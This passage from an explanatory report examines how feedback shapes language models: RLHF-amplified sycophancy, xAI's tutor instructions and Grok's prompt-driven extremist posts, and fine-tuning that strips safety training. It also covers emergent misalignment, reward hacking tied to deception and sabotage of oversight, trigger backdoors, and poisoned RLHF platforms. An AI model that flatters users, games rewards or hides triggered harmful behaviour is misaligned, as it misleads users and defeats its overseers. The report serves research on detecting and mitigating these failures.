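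*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses real participants but does not appear to fill this gap. It describes experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that measured whether conversations with an AI model changed people's beliefs and decisions about public policy, money and health. Tests of this kind could show whether a finished model manipulates people, but not whether training on their approval taught it to.

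### How a slight preference grows in training

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when optimising a reward makes a model more sycophantic. It compares answers that agree with a user's false belief to answers that correct it. Under light optimisation, agreement becomes more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common, even if the correcting answers have a higher average reward.

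A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with the false belief, and every one of them scores $g$ higher than every correction. Under the formula in the first section, the best possible model agrees in a fraction

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{g/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{g/\beta}}$$

If people prefer the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that gap raises agreement from 10% to 23%. If people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, agreement rises to about 45%. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief initially changes much less in absolute terms.

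Shapira and colleagues found such reward gaps on many prompts, and the gaps predicted whether a model would become more sycophantic. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. An operator would have to know which of its users' beliefs were false to apply this penalty without also discouraging agreement with true ones.

### Do people really prefer flattery?

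The theory explains what happens if people favour agreeable answers, but real preferences are more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how strongly answers in three public datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which collected preferences from people in five countries, they were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%.

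Many of these preferences were reasonable, because the user was right and deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt that people's feedback generally teaches models to flatter. But Chatbot Arena voters, who most resemble the users who rated GPT-4o, did favour validation of invalid moral or personal claims. They preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the difference on such claims was slightly negative. How an operator asks for a judgement, and whom it asks, may therefore matter as much as any general liking for praise.

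Personal information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This is relevant to the GPT-4o update because the update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

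Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models at each stage of training, which gave nine comparisons. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

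The largest increase in a single later stage was nearly 12 points, on a test of agreement with users' opinions. It happened when the model OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which don't depend on anyone's approval. Yang and colleagues conclude that the data developers choose for earlier training probably matters more than users' preferences.

Their findings fit the GPT-4o episode. They explain why a model may be sycophantic before anyone rates its answers, while OpenAI was explaining why one version became noticeably more sycophantic than the last. None of the three open models went through OpenAI's combination of changes, so the study can't rule out that thumbs data contributed. But it suggests that removing such data would not eliminate sycophancy.

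### What developers changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures looked good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In its first post, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction would count for much more. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

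Meta has described a stricter approach for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when polite and flattering phrases are common, and the researchers say this reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, so the rating models favoured long answers instead.

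Meta's team still used predicted ratings to help choose which answers the model should imitate. This pushes the model less strongly toward highly rated answers, but doesn't remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring answer from several can also increase sycophancy if many of the top-scoring answers are flattering.

In one of Meta's own updates, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version higher in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues afterwards treated any result above 65% as a warning. That limit protects engagement, which was the product's goal, but it may not prevent flattery, because a flattering chatbot can be very engaging.

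OpenAI and Anthropic now publish sycophancy results for new models, but these are hard to compare. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review of the research, found that researchers define sycophancy differently and seldom ask people whether an answer seems sycophantic. Results also depend on how testers reach a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the chat page with the API, the connection that software uses, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Most automated tests use an API, so their results may not match what people see on the chat page.

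## An operator who tells labellers what to prefer: xAI's Grok

OpenAI does not seem to have wanted a flattering model, but an operator can also deliberately tell its labellers which answers to prefer. In February 2025, Business Insider reported on internal documents from xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok. xAI had told its labellers, whom it calls tutors, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers.

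### What xAI asked of its tutors

Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* describes two principles from the documents. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, xAI also instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

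*Grok AI*, from the personal newsletter The Pratt Perspective, summarises the Business Insider article. It reports that xAI wanted "a hard yes" on whether people can be racist towards white people, and that the company listed racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia as "social phobias" for tutors to avoid unless a prompt raised them. One unnamed worker said the general idea seemed to be "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT". A secondhand summary and one worker's impression are weak evidence of how the whole team rated answers.

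The rule against false balance is sensible for a question such as whether vaccines cause autism. But applying it requires deciding which debates have two good sides, and here xAI made that decision. The answer to the sample question about racism depends partly on how the word is defined. Some people use it for prejudice against any race, and others only for prejudice backed by social power. By fixing the answer, xAI chose a definition for tutors who might have used either.

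xAI presents all this as a correction. Musk has accused other AI companies of letting "woke" political correctness get in the way of the truth, and said xAI would have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a company spokesperson called a later version, Grok 4.20, "the only non-woke AI in existence". Snoswell sees "systemic ideological programming" by a company that claims to be free of bias.

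The documents can't settle this dispute. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues, so Grok may have had a real left-wing lean for xAI to correct. Marking down left-wing slogans could move such a model to the centre or past it, depending on how many answers the tutors marked down and how much those labels counted in training.

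### Why an instruction outweighs a vote

Suppose people split evenly between answers A and B to a political question. A team of 1,500 labellers shares the work equally, which was roughly the size of xAI's team in 2025 according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. One labeller who always chooses B hardly changes the total. If the operator instead tells everyone to prefer B, and 80% obey while the rest keep splitting evenly, B's share of the labels becomes

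$$P = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

Two labellers picked at random will give the same label with probability $P^2 + (1-P)^2$, so the instruction also makes them agree more often.

| Influence on the labels | Share choosing B | Reward gap in favour of B | Agreement between two labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| One labeller in 1,500 always chooses B | 50.03% | 0.001 | 50% |
| An instruction that 80% follow | 90% | 2.20 | 82% |

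Operators usually take high agreement as a sign of good data. Here it shows only that most labellers followed the same rule.

Checks for outliers make matters worse. The filter described in the BlenderBot 3 section removes anyone whose labels a cross-check contradicts at least five times out of ten. If the cross-check were trained on these labels, it would predict B every time. The filter would then keep every labeller who followed the instructions and remove 62% of those who kept using their own judgement. Recruiting more labellers wouldn't reduce the effect either, because they would receive the same instructions.

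The instructions can also outlast the labellers, because an AI judge can score answers by the same manual, as Snoswell explains.

Every operator has to give labellers some instructions, because labellers who have to guess what "better" means will produce noisy data. Instructions that could spread a political slant can also teach a model to refuse to help with a poisoning. The main drawback for an operator with something to hide is that hundreds of people have to read them. Business Insider could report on xAI's instructions because they were written down, whereas a lone labeller can plant a backdoor without a written plan.

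### Incidents with other causes

Grok's best-known failures came through its system prompt, which the operator writes. Changing the prompt affects every conversation at once, without any new ratings or training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) traces several incidents to such changes.

| Date | What Grok did | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ignored sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee's change to the system prompt |
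| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes | An "unauthorized modification" to the prompt |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | New prompt lines that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims |

After the February incident, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025) and that Musk had not been involved. In May, Grok produced text doubting that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change that it said had caused the South Africa replies.

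xAI added the new lines to Grok's prompt over the July 4 weekend, and the worst posts appeared on July 8. That timing fits a prompt change much better than a slow effect of tutors' ratings. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and both explanations may be true. Ratings could still have contributed, since a differently trained model might not have gone from "politically incorrect" to praising Hitler, but we can't tell from the incidents whether they did.

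Training data is another possible cause. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, and the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used them.

Grok 4, released that July, showed that an operator's views can influence a model's answers even when nobody asks for that. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI said that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to match the company. xAI then changed the prompt to require independent analysis.

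### Measuring Grok's politics

The most direct measurement of how Grok's answers changed over time also concerns its prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and recreated earlier versions by restoring old system prompts. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData (2025).

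The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without these prompts, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If the tutors' ratings had given Grok a strong conservative slant, it should have appeared in this version too. The ratings may still have moved Grok from further left to roughly where its rivals were, but checking that would require a copy trained without the tutors' instructions.

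Tests in 2026 put Grok to the right of its competitors but disagree about how far. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations, from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so widely across the 20 scenarios that the result isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. (The paper also gives a score of −22.7 for Grok, although its significance test matches the smaller figure.)

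In a Washington Post test, Grok gave left-leaning answers 40% of the time and right-leaning answers 33% of the time, compared with 80% and 3% for ChatGPT. These figures come from *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, an article in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. A benchmark by the company Vetto ranked Grok 4.3 as the most neutral of five models, with a 72% pass rate, against 57% for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8.

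A much larger split appeared in October 2026, when the research studio Convovo required two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used the API and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

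Web searches probably explain much of Grok's result. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. Tutors might have taught Grok which sources to trust, but a prompt or a search engine's settings could also explain which sources it used. The researchers also found that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions the user could not see.

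Grok also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models judge 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right and penalised socially liberal ones, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. Grok's rating makes it harder to dismiss the result as bias in rival models, but the audit measures finished articles, so it can't separate the effects of training from those of the writing instructions.

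### Fewer generalists and more specialists

In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 members of its annotation team, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). This was about a third of the team. The company told staff that it would rely less on generalist tutors and hire more specialists in fields such as science, finance, medicine and coding.

More layoffs followed in March 2026. By June xAI had also paused the hiring of specialists, at least partly because its personnel department could not keep up, according to Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. Hundreds of tutors remained. An accountant who checks tax answers has fewer chances to apply a rule about "woke ideology" than a generalist who rates conversations on any subject. But a smaller team doesn't necessarily weaken the operator's influence, because the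 share of labels that follow an instruction doesn't depend on how many labellers there are.

By August 2026, xAI had become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and Musk told employees there that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their own contributions. He called the employees the AI's "parents", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. The data may not include employees' judgements of Grok's answers. If it does, the employees who make those judgements will depend on the operator for their jobs, as the tutors did.

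Goals other than political ones may also reach a labelling team this way. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, describe a waiver from spring 2025 that asked xAI's human data team to agree to work with profane content, including sexual material, and connect it to an effort to attract more users. The waiver shows what content the staff had to handle, but not which answers xAI wanted them to reward.

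Outsiders can't check how any of these instructions affected Grok. xAI publishes system prompts, but it scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* on disclosing who the people who produce its human data are, what instructions they receive and how it treats them.

### Political drift that no one ordered

A model's politics can also shift without an instruction about politics, as happened with early ChatGPT models (see the first section). *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only on text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes.

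The labellers' backgrounds don't fully explain this shift, since about half of OpenAI's were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The researchers' instructions, the choice of example answers and the screening test could all have contributed. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

Newer models still tend to lean left, as the seven in *PoliticsBench* did. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show detectable political bias. This is compatible with the Washington Post's figure of 80%, because all of the newspaper's requests were about politics and most people's are not. Neither figure comes from comparing a model before and after preference training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy, so the present lean may come from web text, labellers or the instructions labellers were given.

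xAI's instructions could therefore have been a response to a real tendency. They differ from the earlier cases because the operator named a political target, which also makes them easier to criticise. A company whose labellers happen to share a view has no document for a journalist to find.

### Who decides that an operator's goal is harmful?

In a July 2025 letter to Musk, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, US lawmakers called xAI's failure to prevent Grok's antisemitic posts "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic". xAI removed the posts and apologised. xAI's instructions to its tutors are harder to judge than the posts because the company defends their purpose.

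One view is that a company may give its product an editorial line, as newspapers do, and that people who dislike Grok can use something else. Musk's supporters would add that ChatGPT already has such a line, which OpenAI doesn't admit. On this view, xAI's instructions make the market more balanced, even if Grok itself isn't.

Jillian Fisher, a doctoral student at the University of Washington quoted in The Western Journal, found that people tended to mirror a model's bias after a few interactions, whatever their own party. It is harder to allow for a slant in a chatbot that its maker advertises as a neutral source of truth than in a newspaper whose politics are known. Snoswell considers Musk's approach more honest than his competitors' because his influence is visible, but also more deceptive because he claims to be objective.

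Facts can settle part of the argument. An instruction that led Grok to deny the Holocaust would be harmful by almost any standard. But most political questions require people to add their values to the facts, as the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall says in the same article. Anyone who calls an operator's position on such a question harmful, or calls it a correction, is also taking a position.

The published evidence does not show that the tutors' ratings were malicious feedback, as this report uses the term. xAI says it wants to make Grok more truthful, and a tutor who follows the manual may just be doing a job. If the manual made Grok less accurate, that would be innocent harm, but on a larger scale than any single labeller could cause.

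People who disagree about politics could still agree on how to test such a manual for bias. They could take a question on which it requires a firm answer, swap the groups or parties involved, and check whether it still requires an equally firm answer. If it requires balance instead, it favours one side. Outsiders can run this test only if the operator publishes the manual, as xAI already does with its system prompts.

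## Customers who train a hosted model on their own preferences

xAI could set goals for Grok's tutors because it ran the training. Customers gained a smaller version of this power when developers began to sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads data, the developer trains a copy of its model on that data, and the customer uses the copy through the developer's servers.

OpenAI has offered three forms of this service. In supervised fine-tuning, customers supply example answers for the model to imitate. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they supply preference pairs. In reinforcement fine-tuning, they supply prompts and a grader that scores each answer numerically. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the training system generates several answers to each prompt, grades them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

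The guide's example is a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of each score depends on whether the model picked the right verdict (yes, no or needs review). The other half comes from a second AI model, which compares the first model's explanation with the policy and a reference answer. The customer also writes the second model's instructions.

One customer therefore sets the goal and supplies all the feedback, so in the dilution example from the first section, $q$ is 1 and there is no honest majority. Only the model's earlier safety training and the developer's checks protect against a harmful goal. The damage reaches fewer people, though, because only the customer and the people it serves use the tuned copy.

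### What customers can still buy in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner, because OpenAI offers it only for o4-mini, which it plans to shut down on 23 October 2026.

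Other companies have kept selling fine-tuning. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still expanding reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini on its Foundry platform, adding new AI graders and lowering prices. After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote that businesses could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Anyone with suitable computers can also download an open model and train it without a provider looking at the data.

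### Harmful, disguised and ordinary data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to clearly compare customers who mean harm with customers who don't. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on openly harmful examples, on examples designed to look innocent, and on ordinary public datasets. They sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many received the worst score.

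| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 disguised examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on just ten openly harmful examples cost less than \$0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%. The disguised examples contained no toxic language but raised the rate almost as much.

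The results for ordinary data matter more to most customers. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers, similar to what a company might use to make a model more useful. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. The damage was uneven, and requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those the tuned models resisted least.

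Malicious customers did far more damage with far fewer examples. But a developer that finds a tuned model answering a quarter of harmful requests can't conclude that the customer wanted this. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a school that tunes a model as a tutor might weaken the model's safeguards without noticing and then give it to teenagers.

### The same harm as preference pairs

Qi and colleagues used example answers rather than preferences in all these experiments. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) compared the two on the same material. They wrote 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one, and labelled the harmful answer as better. They tested the tuned models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home safety.

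| Model | Before tuning | After example answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 54% to 56% | 67% to 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 46% to 47% | 30% to 31% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the harmful answer a higher probability, after adjusting for length. By this measure, DPO did more damage than training on example answers to one model and less to the other. When Puri and Prakash let the models write freely, 1.2% to 8% of the answers were misaligned after training on examples, compared with none of 800 after DPO. As in the backdoor experiment by Wu, Hong and colleagues, DPO could change which answer a model ranked higher without making it write that kind of answer. For a small model and a small dataset, preference pairs therefore look less dangerous than the same content presented as examples, but two 8-billion-parameter models are weak evidence for a general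 rule.

### When the reward favours bad answers

A customer with a narrow harmful goal may get a model that misbehaves much more widely. Betley and colleagues found this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it said AI should enslave humans.

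Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They created 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Tuning a model on wrong answers in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, while tuning on correct answers did not. For example, a model tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

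In their next test, which resembled reinforcement fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers about health, law or cars, or to insecure code. For comparison, they trained other copies with a grader that rewarded accurate answers. Rewarding inaccurate answers or insecure code also caused significant misalignment in many of the fields, even though the grader only scored the model's own answers and gave it no text to imitate. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains something like it.

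In the reinforcement learning experiments, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it. In the experiments with example answers, safety training made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on answers it writes itself. Rando and Tramèr's labeller was also limited by what the model wrote, and OpenAI's guide warns customers that a model that never succeeds at a task to begin with can't learn it through reinforcement learning.

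That protection has limits. Puri and Prakash report that Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) trained open models with an AI grader. They found that, after a slow start, this produced stronger misalignment than training on the same number of example answers. Even scoring rules that seemed harmless could cause misalignment. A customer might therefore misalign a model just by writing a bad rule, depending on what the model learns from it.

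One common result of a bad rule is reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. According to the abstract quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Anthropic's researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. They found that ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in chats but not when it acted as an agent. But the models in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* cheated often without becoming broadly misaligned. In Wang and colleagues' test on real coding problems, cheating led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to the malicious answers that bad advice had produced.

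### Why a narrow goal spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active in text where morally questionable characters speak. It became more active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the tuned models.

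This suggests that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it on wrong answers in one field strengthens the characters who would give them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model initially gives a generally malicious speaker a probability of one in a thousand and a speaker who lies only about cars a probability of one in a million. Bad car advice fits both equally well, so training on it strengthens both by the same factor, and the generally malicious speaker remains a thousand times more likely.

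It would also explain the result of a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The misalignment disappeared, perhaps because a helpful teacher would write the same code. Anthropic's researchers likewise kept cheating from leading to other bad behaviour by presenting it as acceptable during training. The effect of training seems to depend on the intention the data imply as well as the behaviour they reward.

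Later research has partly supported this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that several groups found nearly the same internal pattern in models tuned on different data. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whom Puri and Prakash cite, found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if training penalises drift from the original model. Without the penalty, the broad behaviour fits the data better for the same size of change to the model. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows that changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, can make misalignment much stronger or weaker. If two datasets produce different amounts of misalignment, the difference may therefore have little to do with how harmful their goals are.

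Good behaviour may spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. OpenAI reports that the improvement extended beyond the training tasks.

### When the platform corrupts an honest customer's feedback

A customer also has to trust the service that does the training. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, by Entezami and Naseh (2025), describes a platform whose owner, or an intruder, wants to misalign its customers' models. The platform uses a classifier to find preference pairs on a chosen subject, such as hate speech, and alters them before training. It leaves everything else unchanged, so it looks like a legitimate tool.

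The labels were sound when the customer sent them to the platform, so checking the labellers again would reveal nothing. An overall test of the finished model might not help much either. If pairs on the chosen subject make up 2% of the test and the model's accuracy on them falls from 75% to 25%, its overall accuracy drops only from 75% to 74%. A customer could hold back some pairs and compare accuracy subject by subject, or train on the same data with a second platform.

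Entezami and Naseh carried out this attack as a demonstration and did not report a real platform doing it. Customers also rely on ready-made reward models, many of which developers download from public sites, and a corrupted one could do similar damage. When Puri and Prakash tuned a leading open reward model on their 1,000 harmful pairs, it went from never preferring the harmful answer to preferring it in 88% of new pairs after training on medical data and in more than 95% after training on financial data. A control model trained to prefer polite medical answers preferred the harmful answer in under 10%.

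The corruption was hard to see in standard benchmark scores. The original scored 83.8% on RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models, and the two corrupted versions scored 79.0% and 78.5%. An uncorrupted rival scored 77.9%, so a customer comparing it with either corrupted version by total score would have picked the corrupted one. The corrupted versions' safety scores had fallen by 6.6 and 11 points, but a customer would need the original's results to notice.

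### Screening data and scoring rules

Qi and colleagues tested how well automatic filters recognised their 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and two other tools flagged at most 27% of either. GPT-4, given the usage policy and a detailed rating scale, assigned all 100 the worst score. But none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the disguised examples. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data at the time had let all the attacks through.

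OpenAI now screens training and test files automatically before reinforcement fine-tuning begins. Better models have probably improved such filters since 2023, but training on ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data contains nothing to flag.

It is harder to judge a scoring rule by reading it. A rule that rewards a sales assistant for each completed purchase contains no harmful words, but it might teach the model to lie about products. A developer could run the rule on pairs of good and bad answers to see which score higher, but the developer would still have to guess what kinds of bad answer the model might discover in training.

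### Limiting what the model learns

A single customer's data is not diluted by other people's feedback, but the developer can also partly make up for this by adding safety examples. When Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones reduced the rate of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten to the disguised set reduced it from 87.3% to 13.0%, while adding 1,000 to Alpaca reduced it only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Every tuned model was still less safe than the original.

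*Antibody* (2026) proposes a more selective defence, which gives harmful examples less weight during training so that the model learns mainly from the benign ones. Its tests show less harm and better performance on the customer's task. However, *Token Buncher* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning can readily bypass defences built for training on example answers, and proposes one designed for training on rewards. When the customer supplies only prompts and a scoring rule, a defence like *Antibody* has few, if any, harmful answers to give less weight.

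If misalignment appears, a little further training may reverse it. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all its broad misalignment. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. A developer could therefore make a model look well behaved in general while it still pursues the customer's narrow goal.

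### Tests before release

OpenAI tests every model that comes out of reinforcement fine-tuning in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the problem. OpenAI can block the model because it controls the servers. It also tells customers to run their own tests, which seems wise because the 13 categories don't include insecure code or factual errors.

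A determined customer might also hide harmful behaviour behind a trigger. When Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this, it gave answers rated most harmful to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, models were tuned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and they also became broadly misaligned only when it was present.

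Developers can also look inside their own models. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, misalignment appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment scores were still zero. This could provide an early warning, but the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they compared each model with a slightly earlier version.

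### Identity checks and usage terms

OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning only to organisations that had verified their identity, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. At the same time, it let every paying API customer tune GPT-4.1 nano on example answers, McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Verification makes it harder for someone the company has banned to return under another name, but it doesn't stop a legitimate business from training on carelessly chosen data. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the cheaper, more open service deserved at least as much caution.

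A developer's usage terms can forbid harmful purposes and require customers to test their models before release. The developer can enforce these terms more easily on a hosted model, which it can switch off, than on a downloaded one. Qi and colleagues found it unclear in 2023 who would be liable if a customer removed a model's safeguards, on purpose or by accident, and the model then hurt someone. They argue that a company tuning a model for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the original developer did.

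## Labellers who misreport to get their way: the limits of strategyproof training

When several labellers train a model together, one who expects to be outvoted can sometimes get a better result by giving false answers. A customer who tunes a hosted model alone has no other labellers to outvote. This kind of misreporting is called strategic feedback, and it need not be malicious. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Researchers have tried to design strategyproof training methods and have proved that they can involve large trade-offs.

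### How a false comparison pays off

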